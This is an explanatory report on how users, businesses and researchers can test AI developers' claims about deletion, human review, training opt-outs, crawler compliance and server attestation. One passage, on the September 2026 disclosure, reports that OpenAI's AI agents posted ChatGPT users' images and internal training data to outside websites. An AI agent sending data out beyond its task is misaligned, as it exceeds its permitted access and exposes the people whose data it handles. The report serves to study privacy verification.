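The request can also ask for a record that the developer says it keeps. OpenAI, for example, says it keeps an audit record when someone asks it to delete personal data, so that it can verify that it complied. If OpenAI can't find this record, its deletion process has a problem. Finding it shows only that OpenAI registered the request, since the deletion itself could still have failed.

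### Comparing temporary and ordinary chats

A temporary chat is supposed to stay out of the user's history and later conversations. A checker can type an invented fact into a temporary chat and a similar one into an ordinary chat, then look for both in the history, the list of saved memories, the export file and new conversations. If the fact from the temporary chat turns up in any of these, the chat was not kept separate.

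Some apparent failures are normal behaviour. According to a copy of OpenAI's consumer data page from 2 December 2026, a temporary chat can draw on existing memories if the user has chosen to personalise it. It should not create new memories, but it becomes an ordinary chat if the user saves it. Gemini uses the last 24 hours of a temporary chat as context, so its answers can refer to something from earlier that day in the same chat.

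Comparing ordinary and temporary chats tests how the product treats them, but the difference in how companies store them may be much smaller. ChatGPT has the same 30-day limit on keeping temporary chats and ordinary chats that the user deletes at once, and the 2025 court order covered both.

### A canary deletion test

A canary is a unique record that someone plants to see whether it turns up later. To test deletion, the checker types an invented fact into a chat, deletes the chat, and later asks the chatbot for the fact. The fact has to be impossible to guess. Suppose it is the name of an imaginary boat, made of four words picked at random from a list of 2,048. There are 2,048<sup>4</sup> possible names, or about 18 trillion, so a chatbot that gives the right one almost certainly got it from a stored copy. Ordinary words are better than a random code because a privacy filter might remove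 anything that looks like a password.

To test ChatGPT's 30-day promise on a personal account, a checker would turn training off, because OpenAI's exception for de-identified chats applies to people who allow training. They would leave memory on so that ChatGPT can use earlier conversations.

- **7 December 2026:** The checker saves dated copies of OpenAI's policies and describes three boats at three invented rowing clubs. Boat A goes into an ordinary chat that the checker will delete, boat B into an ordinary chat that stays, and boat C into a temporary chat.
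- **8 December:** In a new personalised temporary chat, the checker asks for the name of each club's boat, and then downloads an export. An ordinary chat would be a poor place to ask, because the answer would become a lasting new copy of the canary.
- **9 December:** The checker deletes the chat about boat A, along with any saved memory that mentions the boat. The 30 days start.
- **10 December:** The checker asks again and downloads a second export.
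- **11 January 2027:** The period ended on 8 January. The checker asks a third time, downloads a third export and sends an access request. The request identifies the deleted chat by its date and title but doesn't repeat the boat's name.

Boat B is the control. If ChatGPT can't name it, the product isn't looking up old chats, so its failure to name boat A isn't evidence of deletion. ChatGPT should also be able to name boat A on 8 December, before the deletion. Otherwise the checker can't know that the product could ever have found it.

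| Result | What it suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT never names boat B | The recall test isn't working | Rely on the exports and the access request |
| ChatGPT names boat A on 10 December | A memory or summary has outlived the chat | Search the saved memories, delete what is there and repeat |
| Boat A appears in an answer or export on 11 January | A readable copy has outlasted the promised period | Save the evidence and ask OpenAI which exception applies |
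| Only the access request turns up boat A | OpenAI has a copy outside the normal product | Ask whether it is a safety record, a legal hold or an error |
| ChatGPT names boat C in a different chat | The temporary chat has left a memory | Repeat with a new boat, checking that nobody saved the chat |
| ChatGPT names only boat B after the deletion, and the request finds nothing | Deletion worked as far as the checker can see | Record the dates, settings and app version |

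The last of these results, the clean one, leaves much unproved because a chatbot can only repeat what the product feeds into it. It has no reason to have access to backups, abuse-monitoring logs, reviewers' files or a lawyer's locked archive. Someone who ran this test in late May 2025 could have got clean answers from ChatGPT while OpenAI was preserving the deleted chat under the court order. The access request might have exposed that copy, depending on how fully OpenAI replied.

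Finding no trace of one deleted test chat is weak evidence against occasional failures. If deletion fails independently for 5 per cent of chats, the chance that 59 deleted test chats are all clean is 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or just under 5 per cent. A checker with 59 clean results can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. This counts only failures that the test could have detected, and the confidence should be lower if all 59 chats were in one account, where the same fault might affect all of them or none.

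### Who reads the chats

None of these tests reliably shows whether a person has read a conversation. A user could paste in a web address that appears nowhere else and watch for visits, but a visit might come from an automated scanner, and a human reviewer might read the conversation without opening the link. The best recent evidence about human readers comes from a leak.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media on 14 September 2026, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation. The contractors rated and criticised the chatbot's replies, partly to make it less sycophantic. Cox had seen internal documents and real prompts, some of which contained sensitive personal information. OpenAI said it tried to remove personal information before the prompts reached the reviewers, but acknowledged that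 sensitive details could still get through.

Reviewers did not see usernames, but *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that they could see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for and where they might live. OpenAI uses a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal details. According to its own documentation, the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. Even a perfect filter for names would leave some people recognisable, such as the only vet in a small town describing a dispute with a neighbour. Neither report gives the rate at which identifying details reached reviewers.

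Cox asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. According to Constantin, OpenAI did not answer before publication and afterwards pointed to a help page.

In its US privacy policy at the time, dated 18 May 2026, OpenAI told users that it might train on their content and share data with vendors. The policy listed many kinds of vendor, such as cloud hosts, customer service firms and providers of "support and safety services", but did not mention people who read chats to improve the models. OpenAI introduced the list with "including", so it did not present the list as complete. Its page on training did not mention human readers either, in the March 2026 version on its policy site or the June version in its help centre. Europeans should compare the practice with OpenAI's separate *Europe privacy policy*, which the company had updated on 24 August.

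The December copy of the consumer data page is much more explicit. It allows authorised staff and "trusted service providers" to access content for several reasons, including to improve model performance, unless the user has opted out. It also mentions sending "select portions" of content to service providers for data annotation (labelling and rating examples). A December copy can't establish what the page contained in September, so a checker would need an archived version from before the 14th. If the wording was already there, OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but on a help page that few users would have had reason to open.

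None of these documents promised that only machines would read chats, so the reports don't show that OpenAI broke a commitment. They do show that a careful reader of the privacy policy and the training page would have missed an important part of what "improving our models" involved. The omission may matter legally, because Europe's top court held in 2025 that companies must give people this kind of information when they collect the data.

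Anthropic told reporters that it also uses human review, for users who have switched on the relevant setting, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google warns users more prominently. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* describes a message in the app that begins, "Humans review some saved chats to improve Google AI." The message tells users to turn off the activity setting if they want to stop this for future chats.

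Turning the setting off does not stop all human reading, though. Google's October 2026 notice says that, even with the setting off, Google uses chats to protect itself, its users and the public, "including with help from human reviewers". HotHardware's *Google Responds To Privacy Concern Backlash About Gemini AI Data Collection* quotes a past Google statement that chats with the setting off are "not being reviewed or used to improve AI models", which many people would take to mean that nobody reads them. The notice and the statement are compatible only if "reviewed" in the statement means "reviewed to improve AI models". A user who needs to know that no person will read a chat would need to ask Google specifically about safety review.

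## Checking whether data was kept out of training

Developers promise consumers not to train on their chats after they opt out, and promise businesses not to train on their data unless they opt in. Some also promise that their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, will stay off pages whose owners forbid crawling. A developer can keep one of these promises and break another, so a checker should test each one separately.

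Users can check the training setting on their own accounts, administrators can check their organisation's, and website owners can see which crawlers visit. But outsiders can't see how the company selects data, filters it and trains a model on it. To check that stage, they have to look for traces of the data in the finished model or persuade the developer to keep a training record that others can verify.

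### Chats after an opt-out

A ChatGPT user can opt out of training by turning off the "Improve the model for everyone" switch or by sending a request through OpenAI's privacy portal. OpenAI says either is enough. According to an unsigned blog post, The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), the opt-out covers only future chats. A checker therefore needs to know when the user opted out.

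The same post collected complaints, made on 9 and 10 September 2026, from people on the discussion site Hacker News who said they had turned the switch off and later found it on. In one case, this happened after the user resubscribed and updated the app. Others, notably in the European Union, said theirs had stayed off for months or years. OpenAI said it respects opt-outs but did not explain the complaints.

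These reports are unconfirmed. Some users may have changed the setting on a different account, and users couldn't tell a deliberate reset from a bug that loses the setting during an update. A checker could turn the switch off on a dozen accounts, take dated screenshots, then update the app on some accounts, let a subscription lapse on others and leave the rest alone. If the switch came back on only after a lapse, the lapse would be the likely cause, and other people could reproduce the fault. Users who don't want to run this test can also send the portal request, which gives them a dated record to cite if they later find the switch on.

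A switch that stays off shows which preference OpenAI has recorded, but not whether the systems that gather training data apply it. Outsiders got a rare look at those systems on 25 September 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports that OpenAI had found 53 cases in which agents posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites at unlisted links. The hosting companies had already removed most of the images, but some were still online. OpenAI said the images came from users who had not opted out of training.

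The leak shows that pictures people upload to ChatGPT can end up in the systems where OpenAI trains and tests models. The pictures were still viewable there, and an agent could copy them. People who allow training might expect a model to learn from their photos, but they probably don't expect that software inside the company could post those photos online.

The leak does not show whether opt-outs work. OpenAI's statement about the 53 images is its own account, and it is consistent with either a working opt-out or one that sometimes fails. If 1 per cent of the images in those systems had come from opted-out users by mistake, a random sample of 53 would still have about a 59 per cent chance (0.99<sup>53</sup>) of containing none of them. OpenAI presumably also decided who had "not opted out" from its record of each user's setting. If the switch had turned itself back on for some users, that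 record would show them as not opted out, so the leak can't settle the Hacker News complaints either.

### Business data

For business products, the main exception to keeping customer data out of training is when an administrator opts in. After the leak, OpenAI said the affected training data would have included business data only in that case. A business customer can therefore start by checking its own settings to see whether anyone has turned sharing on, who can do so, and whether the product logs such changes.

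The customer should also find out which accounts its staff use. If an employee pastes a sales forecast into a personal ChatGPT account, the employer's contract does not cover that chat, and the consumer service allows training on it by default. If the forecast later turned up in a model, the employer could easily blame the product covered by its contract by mistake.

ZDR gives some extra protection, because a developer cannot later train on text it did not keep. But the customer still has to check that the developer did not keep the text, which is hard for the reasons given earlier. Neither the settings nor the contract shows what data the developer trains on. A customer who wants evidence of that can plant test records, as described below.

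### Web pages, robots.txt and server logs

Website owners state their wishes in a text file named robots.txt, which sits at the top level of the site. These two lines tell GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, to stay away from every page:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The robots.txt convention dates from 1994, and the internet's main standards body adopted it formally in 2022. The file does not stop a server from sending a page to any program that requests it, so the site's owner depends on the crawler's operator to read the file and comply.

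Site owners can also make mistakes with robots.txt. Under the standard, if a server refuses a request for the file, crawlers may treat the site as having no restrictions. A site that blocks bots from reading the file therefore communicates no restrictions to a crawler that follows the standard. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) first reported that 25.2 per cent of the top sites it could assess blocked GPTBot, then cut the figure to 16.8 per cent because it had wrongly counted 715 such refusals as bans.

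A website owner can check whether crawlers obey the site's robots.txt file by reading the server log, which records the time of each request, the page requested, the visitor's network address and the name the visitor gave. If "GPTBot" requests a page a week after the file barred it from that page, the owner has evidence that a visitor using that name ignored the file.

Kim, Bock and colleagues ran this test on a busy Duke University website in early 2025 (*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, 2025). They made the site's robots.txt stricter every two weeks and calculated what share of each bot's requests the rules allowed. The table shows the results for six AI crawlers under the two strictest versions. When the rules closed the whole site, only requests for robots.txt itself counted as allowed.

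| Crawler | Had the company promised to comply? | Allowed requests, one folder open | Allowed requests, whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 0% | 3% |

GPTBot's 31 per cent is odd because it complied fully once the whole site was closed. It may have used an old copy of the rules, or another program may have used its name. The test covered a single site, so it is better evidence that these differences exist than of their exact size. In each of the two strictest tests, 15 of 47 bots never requested robots.txt.

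Measurements that identify crawlers by the names in a website's log can be wrong, because a visitor can give any name. An impostor can use an honest crawler's name and make it appear to break a site's rules, and a dishonest crawler can pass as an ordinary browser. According to *terms.txt* (2026), the internet company Cloudflare documented in August 2025 that Perplexity had used undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had banned its declared crawler. If a company publishes its crawlers' network addresses, the site's owner can at least compare them with the log.

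The owner also has to separate training crawlers from fetchers, which collect a page because a user has just asked a chatbot about it, since a fetcher's visit is not evidence of training. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) studied fetchers between September and November 2026 by asking chatbots about pages on their own servers. Each page contained a unique code, which let them match an answer to the request behind it. Anthropic's fetcher read robots.txt before it collected pages, while OpenAI's and xAI's never requested the file. xAI's fetcher also identified itself as an ordinary browser. It sent a median of six requests per question, and its requests came from over a thousand networks.

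Chen and colleagues showed which bots read their robots.txt file, but not whether Anthropic's fetcher obeys a ban, because the file allowed every bot. OpenAI's behaviour matches its current documentation. In August, Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* that the documentation says robots.txt rules "may not apply" to fetches a user starts. In 2025, Kim and colleagues had listed OpenAI as promising that this same fetcher would respect the file, so a site owner who still relies on that promise would be wrong.

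The most quoted figures on compliance mix the two kinds of bot. They come from TollBit, which sells content licensing and bot monitoring to publishers and so has an interest in the problem. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reports that AI bots bypassed robots.txt in 13.26 per cent of requests in the second quarter of 2025, four times the rate at the end of 2024. Digiday gives TollBit's figure for the last quarter of 2025 as 30 per cent. PPC Land (2026) reports a different measure for Europe, where about 15 per cent of identified page-fetching agents reached forbidden addresses in the first half of 2026. These numbers suggest that AI software increasingly disregards robots.txt, but they don't show that training crawlers do. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) summarises earlier measurements, which found that the big AI companies' crawlers generally complied but several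 AI applications did not.

A page can end up in training data even if the developer's own crawler obeys robots.txt. Kim and colleagues note that developers can also use collections that others have gathered, such as Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. A page may have entered such an archive years before its owner wrote any rules, or someone may have copied it to another site. An owner who finds no GPTBot visits in the server log therefore knows only that OpenAI's declared crawler did not collect the page from that server. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined a web-scraped collection of images and captions used for AI training. Of the samples from the collection's 50 largest domains, 90 per cent came from sites whose robots.txt completely barred at least one bot. Some of those bans probably came after the scraping, and the barred bot may not have been the one that collected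 the samples.

### Why membership inference is weak

A checker who can't see how data enters training can examine the model instead. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a document gives the document's likelihood, which measures how well the model predicts it. Training on a document usually raises its likelihood. Membership inference is a statistical test, based on this effect, of whether a particular document was in the training data.

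A model can predict text well even if it wasn't trained on it. For example, it will predict most of a lease it has never seen, because leases are alike. The checker therefore needs to know how well the same model would have predicted the lease if the developer had left that lease out of training, and nobody outside the company has that version of the model.

Many published tests were flawed because they assumed that documents from before a model's training cutoff were in its training data and later documents were not, although old and new documents also differ in topic and style. On several of these test sets, simple programs that never consulted the model beat the best reported methods. A stronger approach trains many comparison models, which takes a lot of computation. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues extended it to models of up to 1 billion parameters (weights) in *Strong Membership Inference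 Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), because they considered the methods that need less computation brittle.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, found a way to get the missing comparison model. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published the model's training data and recipe. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on subject and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. They then reran the last 50 billion tokens of the institute's training with the chosen documents added. The institute's original model could serve as the comparison because, apart from those documents, it was trained on the same data in the same order.

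When a document was new to the model and inserted once, training made each of its tokens about 2 per cent more likely on average. In 85 per cent of pairs, the inserted document gained more than its left-out partner, but the effect was too small and uneven to identify single documents. With the threshold set so that the test wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the left-out documents, it flagged only 3.8 per cent of the inserted ones. If one candidate document in 500 had been in training, over 99 per cent of the flagged documents would be false positives. Without a comparison model, no method flagged more than 1.6 per cent of the inserted documents.

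Training is much easier to detect when the model has seen a document repeatedly. The same test caught 79 per cent of papers that the model had seen eight times. Groups of documents are also easier to detect than single ones. With the twin for comparison, 13 matched pairs gave an 80 per cent chance of detecting training at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Reaching the same chance took 87 pairs when the comparison was an earlier published version of the model, which is closer to what an outsider might have.

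In the study, the model also assigned higher probability to scientific papers that the researchers never inserted, because it had trained on similar papers. This side effect was nearly twice as large as the effect of training on a paper itself. A publisher that compared its articles with unrelated text could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had trained on them. These results come from one small model. Larger models tend to memorise more, but they also train on far more text, so commercial models could be easier or harder to test.

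### Planting randomised canaries

A data owner can create matched pairs in advance instead of looking for them afterwards. Suppose a website owner writes 20 pairs of short passages about imaginary lighthouses, matching each pair in length and style. For each pair, the owner flips a coin to choose one passage, publishes it on a page that robots.txt disallows for crawlers, and keeps the other offline. Before any new model appears, the owner gives a third party a hash of the list of choices, so that nobody can accuse the owner of making the choices later.

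Once the developer releases a model with a training cutoff after the publication date, the owner checks which passage in each pair the model assigns a higher probability. If the model trained on none of the published passages, each has a one-half chance of beating its partner, because a coin flip decided which of the two was published. Twenty pairs have 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, equally likely patterns of wins and losses, and 21,700 of them have 15 or more wins, so the chance of scoring that high without training is about 2 per cent. The chance of 14 or more wins is nearly 6 per cent, so the owner should choose the score that will count as evidence of training before seeing the results.

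The same design works for the other two promises. A user can put the chosen passages into chats after opting out, and a company can put them into its business workspace. Each test needs its own passages, or the checker won't know how they reached the training data. Like the deletion test, each also needs a control, which here is a second set of pairs placed where the developer may train on them, such as in an account that allows training.

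Anyone can compute likelihoods for a model whose weights are public, but many commercial services don't report them for text that the customer supplies. With those services, the checker can use a cruder test: give the chatbot the start of a passage and see whether it supplies an invented name from the rest of the passage. Web search has to be off, or the chatbot may look the page up. Scoring a passage also sends it to the developer, so the unpublished partners are no longer secret after the first test, and the checker should not reuse them for a later model.

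A score of 15 or more would be good evidence that the published passages reached the training data, but it wouldn't show how they got there. Another company could have collected them with a bot that ignored robots.txt and then sold them, and the developer might not have known.

A low score is much harder to interpret. If the published passage wins 85 per cent of pairs after training, as Banaei and colleagues found when they could compare the model with its twin, 20 pairs have about a 94 per cent chance of producing at least 15 wins. With only the raw likelihood, their test did barely better than guessing on ordinary documents. If the published passage wins 52 per cent of the time, the chance of at least 15 wins is about 3 per cent, hardly more than with no training. So a checker who published each passage once and has no comparison model will almost always get a null result, whether or not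 the developer trained on the passages. The test is more likely to detect training if the checker publishes many copies of each passage, uses more pairs or compares the model with an older version.

A canary can also go undetected for other reasons. The developer's filters may remove odd passages about lighthouses but keep the site's real articles. The developer may have saved the data for a later model, or used it to train a safety filter that the checker never tests. Later training also weakens a canary's effect. In the OLMo study, documents inserted near the start of the stage had kept at most 21 per cent of their peak effect by the end. Turning the model into a chatbot weakened the effect less, leaving 89 per cent of the average effect.

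### Proving what went into a training run

A trainer could resolve much of the doubt about whether data was kept out by recording the training as it happens. In September 2026, Liu and Sharma designed a system for this in *Training Witnesses*. It relies on training being made up of many small updates. In each update, the training program reads a batch of data and slightly adjusts the model's weights.

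For every update, the system logs a summary of the weights before and after, a fingerprint of the data, and a hash of the optimiser state (the running figures that the program carries from one update to the next). Each entry is signed and includes a hash of the previous entry, so the trainer can't rewrite the middle of the log undetected. The weights at the end of one update must also match those at the start of the next.

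Storing a full copy of the weights at every update would be far too slow, so the system stores a sketch. It multiplies each table of weights by a fixed, much narrower table of numbers and hashes the result. A change to only a few weights will alter the sketch. If the narrow table has 100 columns, any change that leaves the sketch the same must alter at least 101 weights in every row it touches.

A log records two kinds of fingerprint for each batch of training data. One is a secure hash of the whole batch, which commits the trainer to its contents. The other is a faster hash of every run of tokens of a chosen length. Anyone who has a passage can compute its fingerprints and search the log for them without seeing the training data. The search finds only exact matches, so it would miss a paraphrase.

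The log could still be false if the trainer recorded one batch and used another. To catch this, the system replays a random selection of updates and compares the results with the log. It derives each random choice from the entries the trainer has just committed to, so the trainer can't know in advance which updates the system will replay. The trainer also can't keep restarting until the selection misses the false entries, because an abandoned run counts as a failure.

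In a simplified version of the calculation, the system replays each update with probability *p*, and a replay always exposes a false update. A trainer who makes *k* false updates then escapes detection with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Liu and Sharma replayed 1 per cent of updates. At that rate, a trainer who makes 300 false updates escapes about 5 per cent of the time, while one who makes a single false update escapes 99 per cent of the time. The method is therefore likely to catch a trainer who secretly used a large collection, but it would probably miss one who secretly added a single document to one batch.

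If the trainer used the wrong data, it is reasonable to assume that a replay will expose the false update, because the wrong data would normally change the optimiser state, which the replay compares in full. The paper's formal guarantee is much weaker against someone who edits the weights directly, leaves the optimiser state correct and finds a change that the sketch misses. The replay then catches the change only if it happens to sample one of the altered weights. Liu and Sharma tried to construct such changes in a model with 100 million parameters, and the sketch caught every altered model they report.

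The system was tested on models from 100 million to about 2 billion parameters. With 1 per cent of updates replayed, it detected added, removed and swapped data almost every time, provided the amount was large enough to matter for deliberately corrupting a model. Training the largest model, on two processors, took at most 1.19 times the normal running time and 1.11 times the memory. At that rate, a ten-day run would take just under twelve days. Earlier cryptographic proofs of training were too slow for models anywhere near this size, so this is a large improvement, though 2 billion parameters is still small by commercial standards.

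The person checking the log needs the starting weights, the starting optimiser state and the final weights. The training program can stay secret as long as its hash matches throughout. If the developer also publishes the training data, others can check what went into training and what was kept out. If only the weights are public, they can still check whether particular material, such as test questions, went into training. The log doesn't cover anything that happened before it began, so if the starting weights come from an older model, the proof doesn't include what that model learned.

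Checkers also have to trust the program that writes the log, because it runs on the trainer's machines. In the fast version that Liu and Sharma tested, the program's code is deliberately scrambled, and they assume the trainer cannot forge the program or alter it unnoticed. They describe part of its protection as "best-effort". A version that relies on cryptographic proof would remove much of the need for that assumption but would be slower. Trusted hardware might also protect the program.

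Outsiders cannot use this method on models that the public can reach only through an app or API, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. To connect a log to a model, the checker must compute the sketch from the final weights and find it in the log, and these companies keep their weights secret. Even if OpenAI published an accurate log, its customers could not tell whether it belonged to the model they were using.

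## How attestation shows what software is running

Attestation lets a phone or laptop check which program a distant server has loaded before sending the server anything private. Customers of AI developers face a similar problem, because a training log is of little use to them if they can't tell which model is answering.

### From the chip to the prompt

*OpenPcc* (2026), a research design published in June, shows how this works on hardware that anyone can buy. It runs the AI model in a confidential virtual machine, which is a simulated computer inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Cloud companies run many virtual machines on each physical server and can normally read the memory of all of them. With a TEE, they should not be able to. The exchange has five steps:

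1. The processor starts the virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that only the processor controls. An operator who copies the memory gets scrambled data.
2. The processor and the start-up software hash each piece of software before it runs, and combine the hashes into a measurement.
3. The program creates a pair of keys inside the virtual machine. It gives out the public key, which others use to encrypt messages to it, and keeps the private key needed to read them.
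4. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement, along with a hash covering the public key and a fresh random number.
5. The user's device checks the signature, compares the measurement with a published value, and recomputes the hash to confirm the key. Only then does it encrypt the prompt and send it.

A common way to build the measurement is to keep a running value *m*. When the machine loads a component with hash *c*, it replaces *m* with the hash of *m* and *c* joined. Changing, dropping or reordering any component therefore changes the final value, and software that loads later can't undo what earlier software recorded.

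The public key has to be part of the signed report. Otherwise, someone who controls the network could pass on a genuine report from an honest server but substitute their own public key, and the device would encrypt the prompt with a key that lets them read it. The random number stops an operator from replaying an old report, for example one from before the machine started running different software. In OpenPcc, an Intel service checks the chip's evidence, supplies the random number and signs the final statement, which a device can accept for five minutes.

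The result also depends on which reports the user's device accepts. A virtual machine in debugging mode can expose its memory to the operator, so OpenPcc's client (the software on the user's device) rejects virtual machines in that mode. But the client accepts a processor that Intel marks "OutOfDate", which means it lacks a security update. According to OpenPcc's security analysis, the measurements cover the firmware, operating system and application, but the only processor-side check mentioned in the description of the prototype is of the firmware hash. Anyone judging an attested service needs the client's full list of checks, because a valid signature proves little if the client checks only a small part of the report.

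### The graphics processor and the weights

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so protecting only the main processor would leave the prompt exposed. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a confidential mode in which it encrypts data travelling to and from the main processor and produces its own signed evidence about its firmware and settings. OpenPcc sends the evidence from both chips to the Intel service, which returns one statement covering both. The client rejects the server if either chip fails the check, for example because someone has enabled the GPU's debugging interface.

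This works for one GPU, but the largest models need many. NVIDIA has a method for attesting several of its own GPUs and the switches between them. Attesting a group of GPUs from different makers is still an open problem.

The measurement also doesn't automatically identify the model. The weights are usually separate files that the program loads after it starts, so the same measured program could later load a different model. To prevent this, the developer can write the expected hash of the weights into the program and have it refuse any file that doesn't match. Changing the expected hash would then change the program's measurement. OpenPcc's list of client checks includes no such check, so passing them doesn't show which model the server loaded.

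### Why a measurement means little by itself

In Intel's system, a measurement is a 384-bit hash of software. A user who receives a valid measurement knows that the server loaded the software with that hash, but the software might still save every prompt to disk. Published code, a reproducible build and a transparency log make the measurement informative.

Outsiders can search published code for instructions that keep or send data, but they also need to know that this code produced the program on the server. Building the same code twice often gives two different hashes, because the build tools may record the date or process files in a different order. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone can compile the published code and compare the result with the attested measurement. Tools exist for each layer of a server's software, but according to OpenPcc nobody has yet combined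 them into a reproducible build of a complete confidential server at production scale. If a company publishes only the finished program, researchers can still reverse-engineer it, but this is slower and they are more likely to miss something.

A transparency log guards against a provider that shows everyone a harmless version of its software and secretly runs another. Suppose a provider builds and properly signs a version that records one journalist's prompts. A device that accepts anything with the provider's signature would accept it. If devices refuse software whose measurement is missing from the public log, the provider has to list that version where others can see it.

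These logs typically use a Merkle tree. The log hashes its entries, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. Changing any old entry changes this final hash. Proving that an entry is in the log takes one hash per level of the tree, so 20 hashes are enough for a log of about a million entries. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so users or independent monitors have to compare the final hashes they receive.

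Someone also has to read the log's entries. Browsers have used similar logs for years to catch fraudulent website certificates. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) analyses this system mathematically. Chrome can audit certificates against the logs, but the guarantees hold only for the connections it audits. Some copies of Chrome don't audit at all, and the rest check only a random portion of certificates. The paper also found that who can be held accountable depends on what the log contains. For AI software, a log of hashes can help expose a provider that ran an unlisted program, but showing that a listed program was harmful requires the program itself.

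### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) originally ran entirely on Apple's own chips. Researchers can read the server programs in Apple's public log but can't rebuild them, because Apple has published only part of the source code and build process. *OpenPcc* criticises Apple for running the service and certifying the hardware, which leaves outsiders with no independent check if someone inside Apple abuses the certification system. Apple has commissioned an independent examination of its controls over the system that prepares PCC servers for use, which provides some reassurance, but users can't repeat the examination.

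In June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chips. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to base attestation on hardware from at least two independent vendors for parts that could leak user data if compromised. This partly meets the criticism in *OpenPcc*, because if one vendor's signing keys leaked, an attacker would still have to defeat the other vendor's check. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust.

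Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service, to make it harder to secretly add a tampered server. It stores the keys that the servers attest to in a separate confidential virtual machine, isolated from outside input, so a flaw in the software that reads users' requests should not expose the keys directly. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Apple and Google also developed open-source host software, the layer that runs the virtual machines.

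In June, Apple was still planning to phase in the protections during a summer preview, publish all the programs, give researchers access to live servers in a research mode, and update its security guide later in the year. A checker should confirm that Apple has done each of these before relying on the June description. Researchers inspecting PCC have already found problems, including a flaw described in Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) that earned a researcher $150,000.

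The extension also raises the question of how users could verify where PCC had processed a request, which a developer asked on Apple's forum in *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*. A software measurement can't show this, because the same program has the same hash in every country. InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple was keeping its own servers running in parallel and that the companies had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions were involved. A customer that must keep data in one country would need a contractual promise or other evidence.

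### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's Private AI Compute service runs Gemini models for features that handle sensitive data. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes how a request travels from the user's device to a "frontend" server protected by an AMD TEE, then through further servers to Google's AI chips, called TPUs. The device checks the frontend and relies on it to check the servers behind it.

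The servers check one another against reference values that Google keeps internally. Google gives a secret key to each server that passes, and users' devices connect only to servers that can prove they hold such a key. If Google added reference values for the wrong program, users' devices could not directly detect the error.

Google publishes the hashes of its server programs in a public ledger before those programs handle traffic. An auditor who has seen a program can confirm that it matches the ledger, but everyone else sees only the hash. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed the frontend's source code and the ledger's cryptography. At that stage, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so.

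*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google published an updated technical description, a tamper-proof public record of its server software, and new audit results. Private AI Compute had until then erased everything when a task ended, but Google announced that it now plans to keep users' context in encrypted storage, with the keys only on their devices. A checker who had verified that the service erased the data would then have to test a different claim, that Google stores the data but can't read it.

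In November, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* described a new TPU for confidential AI that works alongside AMD processors. With an outside company's chip in each server, users don't have to rely on Google alone, though Google still makes the TPU.

The table compares what outsiders can verify. The Google column describes the 2025 design, and the column for PCC on Google Cloud is based on Apple's and Google's announcements from June 2026.

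| | PCC on Apple chips | PCC on Google Cloud | Private AI Compute | OpenPcc prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user's device checks | The server runs software in Apple's public log | The server runs software approved by Apple | The frontend; Google's servers check the rest | Both chips' evidence and the server's key |
| What outsiders can examine | The programs and some source code | Open-source host software; Apple promised all the programs | Hashes; auditors have seen some source code | The prototype's source code |
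| Can outsiders rebuild the software? | No | The announcements don't promise it | No | Not yet |
| Who vouches for the hardware | Apple | At least two independent vendors for the parts that could leak data | AMD for the main processors, Google for the TPUs | Intel and NVIDIA |

*OpenPcc* is inconsistent about whether Google separates the operator from whoever vouches for the hardware. The summary table lists Google as separating them, but the text lists Google with Apple as failing to do so. Google's own description mostly supports the text, because Google makes the TPUs and runs the service that hands out the servers' keys.

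### What an open design costs

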